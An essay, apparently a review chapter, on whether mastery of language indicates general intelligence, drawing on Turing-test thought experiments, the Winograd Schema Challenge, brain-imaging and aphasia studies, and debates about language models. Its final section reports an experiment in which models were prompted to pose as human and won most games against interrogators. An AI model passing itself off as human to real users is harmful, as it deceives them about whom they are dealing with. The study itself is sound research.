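Block wanted a definition that didn't depend on how gullible the judges were. He considered defining conversational intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then argued that Blockhead, with its table of stored replies, could meet even this definition without being intelligent.

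The usual reply is that the table would be too large to build. If a message can be 100 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 20,000^100 possible messages, or about 10^430. Most of these are gibberish, which the table could treat alike. But 100 words of English run to about 600 characters, and at one bit per character there are still roughly 2^600, or 10^180, plausible messages. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10^80.

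Dennett concluded in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that passing the Turing test is, in practice, good evidence of thinking. Nobody can store answers to everything people might ask, so a machine that copes with whatever they ask must work its answers out. He thought a few well-chosen questions would expose a machine that couldn't, which he called the quick-probe assumption. The point about storage clearly applies to language models, since a model with a trillion parameters stores something like 10^13 bits, far too few to hold Block's table. But a system without such a table can still generate replies by rules that have little to do with what the replies are about, as ELIZA did. Whether a few questions would expose it depends on how hard they are to answer by such rules.

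Block's example is about what makes something intelligent. He believes this depends on its internal processing, although he allows that Martians who think very differently from us could be intelligent too. *Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* argues instead that the machine in his example lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

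John Searle's Chinese room (1980) raises a similar question. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those he receives. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man follows one without understanding Chinese. Critics answered that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. This dispute has little bearing on language as an indicator of what a system can do, because Searle grants that the replies are as good as a native speaker's. It matters much more to people who require human-level AI to have a mind.

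### A pronoun that could turn on any fact

Dennett took one of his examples of a good probe from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If we replace "feared" with "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be relying on what they know about councils, demonstrations and reasons for refusing permits. Interpreting other sentences requires knowing how objects fit into containers, or how ungrateful people behave. A machine that could interpret every such pronoun would seem to need all of people's everyday knowledge.

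Researchers call a problem AI-complete if they believe that only a system with general intelligence could solve it. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. When computer scientists call a problem NP-complete, they have a proof that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in a large class. Nobody has a comparable way to convert other tasks, such as plumbing, into language problems, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. The claim that language understanding is AI-complete is therefore a conjecture that it can't be achieved without general intelligence.

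Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 to test the conjecture. Each item comes from a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. A tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks which noun the pronoun refers to. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. They rejected one in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

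Systems came close to human scores on the test in less than a decade. In a 2016 competition on 60 related pronoun problems, the best of six systems scored 58%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 sentences scored only 57.1%, in 2018. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 with a pretrained language model. By November, another team had reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

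*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a later review co-written by some of the people who had built the test, concludes that a system's success on the sentences does not show that it has common sense, let alone intelligence. One reason is that 37 of the 273 items were flawed because word association was enough to solve them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed, and people talk about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. The review also cites a 2021 study by Elazar and others, which attributed models' high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the scores fell significantly. Models that chose the right answer also often could not pick the right explanation for it.

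The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted much of this in February 2011. He wrote to Ernest Davis, who was then building the collection, that a prize would attract clever tricks for this one type of sentence rather than work on the general problem of understanding.

A defender of AI-completeness can say that the models had learned some common sense from text, and that their lower scores under stricter conditions showed how much they still lacked. That is reasonable, and later models are far more capable than those of 2019. But the original argument was that interpreting a pronoun could depend on any fact, and a few hundred sentences sample only a tiny fraction of those facts. A system could get 90% of ordinary pronouns right with modest knowledge and fail on the rest. The episode also weakens Dennett's quick-probe assumption. The permit sentence was a good probe while it was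 unexpected. Once researchers had published hundreds of sentences in the same format, and others had produced large collections of similar ones for training, a correct answer was much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

### What it takes to predict text

The systems that beat the challenge all learned first by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective novel to explain why prediction might teach a machine so much. Predicting the murderer's name when the detective announces it on the last page requires following the plot and weighing the clues. Similarly, arithmetic helps in predicting the total on a bill, and some understanding of people helps in predicting how an angry customer will reply. Whatever shapes a text leaves patterns in it, so a model that captures those causes should predict better than one that captures only which words tend to go together.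 Prediction can even be harder than writing, because a chemist recording a measurement only has to read the instrument, while predicting the figure requires some knowledge of chemistry.

Information theory makes this argument precise. If a model gives a word probability p, the ideal code for that word is log₂(1/p) bits long. A word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Someone can send a text in about the total of these lengths to a person who has an identical copy of the model, so better predictions make the message shorter. Pretraining reduces the loss, which is the average code length up to a choice of units. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, has offered prize money since 2006 for compressing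 a sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that better compression requires more intelligence.

A language model's average loss may barely change when the model learns to reason. Suppose that one word in 1,000 needs hard reasoning, and that a model without the reasoning gives the right word a probability of 1/8. A better model that is almost certain of the word reduces the loss on it by about 3 bits, or 0.003 bits per word when averaged over the whole text. If English takes about one bit per character, or roughly 5 or 6 bits per word, the average loss has fallen by about 0.05%. Another model could match this improvement without learning anything about reasoning if it reduced its loss by 0.06 bits on each "the", which makes up about one word in 20.

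| Improvement | How often it applies | Saving each time | Saving per word of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard word, from 1/8 to near certainty | 1 word in 1,000 | 3 bits | 0.003 bits |
| "The", from 1/4 to 1/3 | 1 word in 20 | 0.415 bits | 0.021 bits |

The second model improves seven times as much, though most people would say the first made the more important advance. The detective novel is an even more extreme case. With ten equally likely suspects, working out the murderer saves at most 3.3 bits, or about 0.00004 bits per word over an 80,000-word novel.

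One good reply is that as a model masters spelling, grammar and common phrases, a larger share of any further improvement must come from hard words. Another is that averaging obscures the hard words only in the reported score. Ten trillion words of training text would contain ten billion hard words, and the model is corrected each time it misjudges one. Predicting text could therefore be an excellent way to teach reasoning even though the loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned it. To find out, testers have to score the hard words separately, which is roughly what they do with benchmark questions. Models that compress text better tend to score higher on benchmarks, but we can't infer from this tendency across models which ability has improved when the loss drops slightly.

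The argument is also strongest for perfect prediction, which no model achieves. A model can often predict the murderer in a detective novel because it has read a review that gives away the ending.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however well it predicts. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the speakers.

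Small talk goes well. Then the other speaker invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how it worked. The octopus can only send a vague, encouraging reply. Finally, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller sent a similar message about a bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice. This undermines the prediction that such a system would have nothing useful to say, though it doesn't refute the argument that these models lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. The octopus could learn only from one pair of islanders, who had presumably never discussed bears, while a language model is trained on survival guides, accident reports and physics textbooks.

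Other critics question the account of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning consists of its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. We understand "postulate", for example, though there is no object to point to. Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith (2021) studied a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value but never sees the values. They proved that such a learner can reproduce the relations of meaning in a language whose expressions keep the same value in every context. If the values can change with context, as they often do in English, the task can become impossible for any program. So text can in principle reveal some kinds of meaning, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for ordinary English.

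Many current models also learn from images and act on computers, so unlike the octopus, they are not limited to text. The argument is much weaker for those systems, but so is the suggestion that language alone produced their abilities.

The octopus story supports language as an indicator more than Bender and Koller's conclusion suggests, because a conversation exposes the octopus. No conversation exposes Searle's room, but the octopus fails as soon as the other speaker needs help with something new. Her request for help is an aggressive probe that tests functional competence, while the small talk tested little more than form.

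### Is extrapolating text what language is for?

Steven Pinker also emphasized intention in a June 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, was superb at extrapolating text. But he said that the main purpose of human language is to express intentions and perceive those of others, and that GPT-3 had no way to do either. He added that people aren't particularly good at extrapolating text. If he is right, GPT-3 had mastered a different skill that happens to produce the same kind of output.

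Pinker thought this explained why nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show what it could do. People now use language models for both. A system can evidently serve people's intentions even if its designers haven't worked out how to represent them, perhaps because later training rewards answers that people find helpful. This is a reason not to infer what a system can do from the task it was first trained on. Their usefulness doesn't show that language models use language as people do, a scientific question that Pinker kept separate from the engineering question of how to build better AI.

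Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, responded to Pinker's claim that "general intelligence" is a meaningless idea, but didn't say whether language is for extrapolating text. He admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but described a machine that nearly anyone would call superintelligent. It would respond to everything as Albert Einstein would have, but a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours.

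Aaronson specified this machine entirely by what it would say. If a text extrapolator could continue any of Einstein's sentences as Einstein would have, including those he had not yet thought of, it would be doing physics. In this extreme case of the prediction argument, extrapolating text no longer seems different from using language, at least for producing scientific results. Pinker replied that AI wasn't heading in that direction, since Einstein worked by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations, while a neural network would learn patterns from billions of solved problems. He also doubted that speed would help much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially and experiments take time. Aaronson answered that he had first imagined a machine with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and only then sped it up.

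The thought experiment shows that a sufficiently good extrapolator would be intelligent by most people's standards, but not that current extrapolators are progressing toward that point. Aaronson accepted that one could consistently think they had made almost no progress. He expected it to be much clearer by 2030 whether models could represent the outside world, reject absurd premises and produce original proofs. He had just agreed to spend a year at OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the question, and he was open about this.

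### Learning a language as the test

Pinker also pointed out that GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Children also need people to talk with, and hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. Perhaps, then, we should test how a machine acquires language rather than how well it uses it.

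Park (2020) proposed such a test in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes three groups of creatures: those that act only on instinct, such as earthworms; those that also learn from their own experience, such as rats; and those that learn from the experience of others. Humans are the best example of the last group because we have language. A rabbit can't learn about lions by trial and error, since the first error would kill it. A person who has never seen cola can learn that it is good by drinking some, or by hearing someone say that they tried a black, sparkling drink and liked it.

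Park counts a message only if it teaches listeners a new policy from the speaker's experience. If a dolphin told others that there was a shark over the reef, they would stay away, but only because they already avoid sharks. If it told them that it had eaten a fish with a shining string attached and had been hurt, and they then avoided bait, they would have learned a new policy. He therefore defines an AI as human-level if, for every possible experience, some description in symbols would change its behaviour as much as living through the experience would.

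Park's test is whether an agent that starts without language can acquire part of one in a suitable environment, without explicit rewards such as points for following an instruction or moving to a named object. Park argues that learning from such rewards is how rats learn, and that "it tasted good" should be part of what the words convey. His team was building a simulated nursery for this test, covering development up to 12 months of age. When the agent's thirst sensor passes a threshold, it cries, and a simulated mother brings a drink and says "Water!" The agent might learn to associate the sound with the sight of water and the relief of thirst, and eventually say "Wada" to make her come.

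Park calls the test sufficient for human-level AI and offers a proof by induction. He argues that an agent that can acquire one new symbol for an experience, without relying on language it already has, can go on acquiring symbols until it has one for every experience. A proof by induction has to show that each step leads to the next, but Park assumes this. Children who learn "water" go on to learn "mortgage" and "unless", but an artificial agent might stop at names for things it can see. Park's nursery was intended to teach only a first few words, so success there would establish only the first step of the induction.

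His definition also seems to rule out people, because nobody learns to swim or ride a bicycle as well from a description as from practice. Some experiences have no adequate description, and this is a more serious problem than the one Park worries about, which is how a tester could check an endless number of experiences.

Language models raise a different difficulty. A neural network knows no language before pretraining, then learns a great deal of it without any reward for the results of its actions. On a literal reading of the test, it passes. Park avoids this by requiring words to connect to what the agent senses and does, a connection he says text-only environments can't provide. That requirement is defensible, but it makes the test depend as much on perception and action as on language.

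The cola example suggests a more practical test than the one Park proposes. A tester could let one copy of an agent discover by accident that a certain command deletes its files, and warn another copy in words. If the warning changes behaviour as reliably as the accident, the agent can learn from reported experience, at least in that case. The tester could then repeat the comparison with more unusual experiences, and check a week later whether the lesson had lasted. Passing these tests would be better evidence of general ability than fluent conversation, because the agent would have to use what it was told to change how it acts.

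Vera, Moya and Barraza (2023) suggest another way to make acquisition more demanding. A machine would start with no stored data, and a human teacher would speak to it until it could describe its surroundings. It would then have to do the same in a second language, perhaps one that is poorly documented or nearly extinct. They would run the test for at least two and a half hours and ask two independent laboratories to confirm any success. The ban on stored data excludes today's language models from the first stage. The second stage would still be worth trying on them, because memorisation could explain little of a model's progress in a language it has barely read.

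## Studies of people and animals

Brain damage or an unusual childhood can leave a person with only one of two abilities that nearly always go together, so such cases help test the theories in the last two sections. People who can reason but can't use language are evidence against the claim that human-level intelligence requires mastery of language (the necessity claim), while people who speak fluently but reason badly are evidence against the claim that mastery of language guarantees the rest of human-level intelligence (the sufficiency claim). Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed both kinds of cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (*Nature*, 2024). They concluded that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested, and that people use it mainly to share thoughts they could have without it.

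Most of the evidence from studies of people and animals is about whether thought requires language. But anyone who judges a machine by its sentences relies mainly on a different assumption, that using language well requires thought. Studying people who think without language therefore reveals little about whether a machine could use language without thinking.

### Locating the language network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises in part of the brain a few seconds after the cells there become more active. To find the areas that handle language, researchers ask a volunteer in the scanner to read sentences, then strings of nonsense words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". Both tasks involve looking at letters, but only the first involves meaning and grammar, so areas that respond more to the sentences are probably processing language. Researchers locate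 these areas separately in each volunteer because their positions vary slightly from person to person.

In most people these areas are connected and lie in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Neuroscientists call them the language network. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, when people understand sentences and when they produce them. It is sensitive to grammar and to the meanings of words, which together make up formal competence.

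Researchers can then measure the same areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network responds little while people do mathematics, solve logic problems, hold things in working memory or work out what someone else is thinking. It also responds little when programmers read computer code, even though code looks like language. Other areas do this work. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult problem, and another set of areas responds when people think about other people's thoughts. Kean, Fung and colleagues, in *Intuitive physical reasoning*, found that reasoning about physical objects doesn't depend on the language network either.

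Logic is a harder case, because people often learn it and express it in sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, 17 of whom had to discover rules that changed one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. The language network responded a little more while they searched for a rule than while they applied one they already knew. The difference was 0.26% of the signal, compared with 1.55% between sentences and nonsense words.

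Another task used arguments in words. In an easy one, volunteers read that no large block is yellow and that a certain block is large, then judge whether it follows that this block isn't yellow. In a harder one, the rule is the same but the block is yellow, and they judge whether it follows that it isn't large. The 23 volunteers read about the same amount in both cases, so any extra activity during the harder arguments should come from the reasoning. The language network responded strongly to both kinds of argument but no more strongly to the harder ones, so it seems to have processed the sentences while other areas handled the logic.

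However, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge, fMRI might not detect a very brief use of language. Scans also can't show whether a task requires the areas it activates. To find out whether a task requires language, we need to study people who have lost it. Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, found that the network responds when healthy people judge pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. But two men with extensive damage to the network judged such pictures as well as healthy people did.

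### Arithmetic and logic without grammar

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men whose aphasia had severely damaged their grammar. After hearing "The man killed the lion", the men had to choose between a picture of that event and one in which the lion killed the man. None did better than chance. Yet they could nearly always tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, which also differ only in the order of their numbers.

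| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom in spoken sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66; guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Subtraction with either number first (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Sums in which brackets change the answer (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

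The sums with brackets are a good comparison because brackets put one expression inside another, much as "the man who killed the lion was angry" puts one clause inside another. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but working from left to right and ignoring the brackets gives 24. The men made quite a few mistakes on these sums, but S.A. made only four by ignoring the brackets, P.R. two and S.O. one. Varley and colleagues also asked for a series of numbers that kept growing without reaching a limit. S.O., a former professor with advanced mathematical training, could no longer put a clause together. He wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, and then began adding more nines, following a rule that he could apply indefinitely.

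Kean and colleagues gave their number-list puzzles to two men with similar damage, neither of whom could reliably tell who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". S.A., by then 78, found 19 of 25 rules, and G.S., 50, found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of a healthy comparison group. The two men also took a standard test that involves choosing the missing piece of a visual pattern. S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26, which puts them above about 99% and 96% of people their age.

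S.A. is the same man in both studies, and he was also one of the two patients who judged pictures of events. Several of the best-known results in this field therefore rest partly on one person, who took part in research for more than three decades. This matters less than it would in a drug trial, because one clear case is enough to show that people can do something without grammar. However, a handful of men is too small a sample to show how common such cases are.

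The cases do show that a language test can mislead. Failing one is usually good evidence against human-level ability, but S.A. would have failed, and an examiner who saw only that result would have badly underestimated him.

### How much language the patients had kept

The second row of the table shows, however, that the three men could still match most words to pictures and could often tell whether two words meant the same thing. They had lost much more of their grammar than their vocabulary. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, think this explains why the men reasoned so well. Their own patients with damaged grammar also did relatively well on reasoning tests. The patients who did badly had deeper damage and couldn't produce meaningful language or match simple words to pictures. Baldo and colleagues suggest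 that people who have lost only grammar may still be able to talk to themselves silently, and that this helps them reason.

Problems with numbers are also common in aphasia. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, note that earlier studies consistently found the worst problems in people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but had great difficulty multiplying and dividing. Many people learn multiplication tables as a chant, so someone who loses the words might also lose the tables. She also made mistakes in subtraction when she had to borrow. Like some children, she took the smaller digit from the larger in each column,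 which turns 52 − 17 into 45.

Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas that do other things, and a stroke can easily damage both. Someone could then lose language and arithmetic together even if neither depended on the other. This is why neuropsychologists usually learn more from a patient who has lost one ability and kept the other than from many who have lost both. The reply is a good one to the argument from averages, but it doesn't fully answer Baldo and colleagues' point that the patients who kept their reasoning had also kept much of their vocabulary.

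A few cases suggest that people can reason about numbers even when their knowledge of words is failing. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* mentions a patient with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. The patient had severe difficulty recalling arithmetic facts but was outstanding at Sudoku. But Sudoku tests only a narrow skill. We can conclude with some confidence that adults don't need grammar for arithmetic or logic, and with less confidence that they don't need words.

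### Fluent speakers who reason badly

Testing the sufficiency claim requires the opposite cases, in which people have good language but impaired reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues cite several genetic conditions that cause intellectual disability but leave language close to typical, including Down syndrome and Williams syndrome. Williams syndrome is the better example, because many people with Down syndrome have serious trouble with grammar. People with Williams syndrome often speak in long, well-formed sentences but struggle to copy a simple pattern of blocks. Fedorenko and colleagues add that schizophrenia can impair reasoning while sparing language, and that many people with brain damage struggle to solve problems but seem to have full command of language. Damage to the multiple demand network in particular lowers scores on tests that involve unfamiliar problems.

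"Full command" here means knowing what words mean and how to combine them. These cases therefore refute the claim that formal competence is sufficient for reasoning, but not the same claim about functional competence. Someone who can no longer plan a journey will also have trouble explaining how to make one, even if the explanation is grammatical. A listener who asked the right questions would find this out, which is roughly what Dennett and Turing expected a good interrogator to do.

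Human cases also can't show how much wider the gap between language and other abilities might be in a machine. No known person speaks perfectly and can do nothing else. A person with Williams syndrome, for example, has a human body, has grown up among people, and can do countless things that we don't think to test.

### Thinking in animals

Animals solve some fairly complicated problems without anything like human language. New Caledonian crows can use a short stick to reach a longer one, then use the longer one to reach food, so planning a few steps ahead evidently doesn't require words. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite experiments on apes, monkeys, elephants, octopuses and their relatives, and babies too young to talk.

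No animal, however, comes close to matching the full range of human abilities. Humans are also the only species with full language, but Fedorenko and colleagues object to crediting language for the difference, because the language network is only one of several brain networks that expanded during human evolution. They think the networks probably grew in parallel, since better planning, understanding of others and communication would each have helped people survive. But they admit that nobody knows whether the growth of one drove the others. Humans differ from other species in so many ways at once that comparisons with animals can't settle this, or show whether Sutton is right that a squirrel has nearly everything a human mind needs.

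### What language adds to thought

The patients in these studies had all learned arithmetic long before they lost their language. The British Psychological Society noted of the 2005 study that people might need language to learn mathematics even if they don't need it afterwards.

Evidence for this comes from the Pirahã and the Mundurucú, two peoples of the Brazilian Amazon who have few words for exact numbers. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that Pirahã adults had trouble matching groups of more than about three objects. That year, Pierre Pica and his colleagues found that Mundurucú speakers could compare and add large quantities approximately, but made mistakes in exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. Varley and colleagues cite both studies and accept that number words may help children acquire exact numbers. Their own patients could do exact sums despite struggling with number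 words, but these patients could still read and write numerals such as 7 and 52. Exact arithmetic may therefore depend on some system of symbols, which people usually learn through language.

Language may also help people understand other minds. Psychologists test this understanding with false-belief tasks, in which someone puts an object in one place and another person moves it while they are away. To predict where the first person will look, one has to understand that they believe something untrue. In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave a mostly non-verbal version to deaf people in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had been developing since the late 1970s. Adults who had grown up with an early form of the language used few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking, and they tended to fail the task. Some of them learned more of these signs in the two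 years after the first test, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too.

People who lose language as adults can do much better. Fedorenko and colleagues cite a man with severely damaged grammar who reasoned about false beliefs as well as healthy people did, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution* reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment in which adults had their capacity for language occupied by a second task. It suggests that, for most adults, language matters while the ability is developing but not afterwards. However, *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports that 14 people who were gradually losing their grammar did worse than healthy people on false-belief videos without words, and that their grammar was the best predictor of their scores. But their disease gets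 worse over time and can affect other abilities, so the effect of losing language is harder to isolate than in people who had a stroke long ago.

Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that even children think in language. They point out that the language network is already distinct from other networks in young children. They also cite deaf children of hearing parents who grow up with almost no language for years because nobody around them signs. These children suffer serious harm, and some of their reasoning develops late, but they can still learn mathematics, work out causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute much of the harm to missing information, since a child without language can't learn from what other people say.

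This distinction matters for AI. If people think in words, a machine that has mastered words has the medium of thought, but if words mainly deliver information, the machine has access to what people know and still needs some way to reason about it. Language is still important on the second view because it lets people pass on what they know. A schoolchild can learn in an afternoon what took mathematicians centuries to work out, whereas crows have to rediscover most of what they know. Fedorenko and colleagues say that our species probably couldn't have succeeded without passing knowledge between generations, which they credit language with making possible.

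### Why vocabulary predicts intelligence in people

Among people, even a short vocabulary test predicts general ability well. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, includes a ten-word vocabulary test. In 1980 the sociologist Lee Wolfle reported that its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on the Army General Classification Test, which also covers arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Vocabulary scores therefore account statistically for about half of the variation in scores on the longer test (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

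People with larger vocabularies can tend to reason better even if language and reasoning use different parts of the brain, just as people with long arms tend to have long legs. People learn most of their words by working out what others mean by them, so those who learn more from each conversation or book end up knowing more words. Good schools and good health also help with both vocabulary and reasoning. People in the same country hear and read roughly similar amounts, compared with the differences between people and machines, so a large vocabulary is a fairly good sign of how efficiently someone learns.

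A language model may know a word because it has read it 50,000 times. In that case, its vocabulary mainly reflects how much text its developers collected, much as Chollet said that a program's skill at chess reflects the work that went into it. A dictionary would get full marks on the ten-word test, but nobody would use the correlation of 0.71 to estimate its spatial reasoning.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. It predicts that AI systems will combine abilities in ways that people don't, with superhuman performance in some areas, subhuman performance in others, and surprising errors even where they excel. If so, we can't assume that correlations found in people also hold in machines. Language and general ability may well be correlated among machines too, but we would have to test machines to find out.

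### Riley's argument and the replies

Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, applied the neuroscience to AI in "Large Language Mistake", an essay The Verge published in November 2025. Relying mainly on the 2024 Nature paper, he argued that human thought is largely independent of language, whereas chatbots are fundamentally models of language, "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language". He wrote that a person deprived of language can still reason and fall in love, but that nothing remains of a language model without language. He therefore saw little reason to expect that more data and computing power would produce human-level intelligence.

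Futurism's article *Large language models will never be intelligent* reported this as a claim about what such models could ever do. Riley later made the more modest claim that scaling up linguistic data won't be enough. That could be true even if language models end up being a large part of human-level AI.

The argument has a gap because it uses "language" in two senses. In the brain studies, it means the processing of words and grammar, but in "language model" it means everything people write, including the results of their thinking. Someone who writes that 17 times 24 is 408 uses the language network to form the sentence and other parts of the brain to work out the answer. A model that learns to predict the sentence is learning from the work of both. The text doesn't show which part of the brain contributed what, so nothing in it restricts the model to learning only what the language network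 does.

A blog reply to Riley, *The Larger Language Mistake*, makes much the same point using Fedorenko and colleagues' statement that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought. It argues that a reflection has to resemble what it reflects, so text should preserve some of the structure of the thinking behind it. It also answers Riley's point about taking language away by noting that removing all neural activity from a brain would leave nothing too, which doesn't show that brains can't think.

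The reply goes too far, though, in concluding that systems that can process language can therefore reason with the structure it contains. A photocopier can reproduce a proof without being able to prove anything. Text may also contain traces of thought that are too faint for a model to learn from. The number 408, for example, doesn't show how anyone calculated it. The reply's demonstration is also weak. Its author gave Claude Opus 4.5 a well-known spoof of a scientific paper in which the word "chicken" replaces every content word, and Claude guessed from the numbers and diagrams that the original subject was image or video compression. This is impressive if Claude worked it out, but it was a single attempt, and Claude may have read about the spoof in training.

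Critics say that text encodes thought, and Riley replies that people know a great deal they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. According to the blog reply, a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding involves. That may be true, but the reader still wouldn't be able to ride. Riley is right that written knowledge is incomplete, though text captures far more of mathematics or law than of cycling.

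He also argued that a model will never produce a scientific revolution because it has no reason to become dissatisfied with its data, as Einstein was with the physics of his day. The blog reply answers that Einstein built on Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz and others, and that dissatisfaction comes from noticing where existing ideas fail, which is a kind of reasoning. Most adults never start a scientific revolution, so failing to start one wouldn't show that a model is below human level.

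Riley's best defence is that intelligence is a vague idea and the human brain is our only clear example of it, so we should use the brain as our standard. This would be a good reason to test for everything that brains do, but not to require a machine to divide up the work in the same way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports Chen and colleagues' point that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, not by looking inside their heads. The brain studies do show that we should be careful about which behaviour we use, because grammar and reasoning can be separate in people. An examiner who wants to know whether a machine can reason should therefore give it problems to solve, and give no credit for well-written explanations of wrong answers.

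Kean and colleagues are more cautious about AI than Riley. They note that some language models have done much better at formal logic when they translated problems into logical notation and passed them to a separate program. This resembles the brain, where language areas read a problem and other areas solve it. But it doesn't show that a model needs a separate program, and models have since solved olympiad problems in ordinary prose. Kean and colleagues leave open whether any system that handled both language and logic would have to keep them apart, or whether the human brain does so only because of how it happened to evolve. They suggest studying this question in artificial neural networks, which researchers can take apart far more freely than a brain.

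## Experiments on conversation and persuasion

For decades, programs played Turing's game badly, so people could only argue about it. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that some programs now play it better than people do. They released their first results in March 2025 and then added a set of longer games, and the journal *PNAS* published the study in May 2026.

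### The three-party test

An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, in side-by-side windows. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose one as the person. Several earlier experiments had used a single witness, and the interrogator decided whether it was human. The three-party version is harder for the machine because interrogators can compare it directly with a real person and know that exactly one of the two is human.

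The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen gave the language models written instructions, or prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included some recent news and the instructions that human witnesses received. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this character after testing five prompts on seven models.

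A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. If interrogators couldn't tell the machine from the human, the win rate would be about 50%.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
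| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

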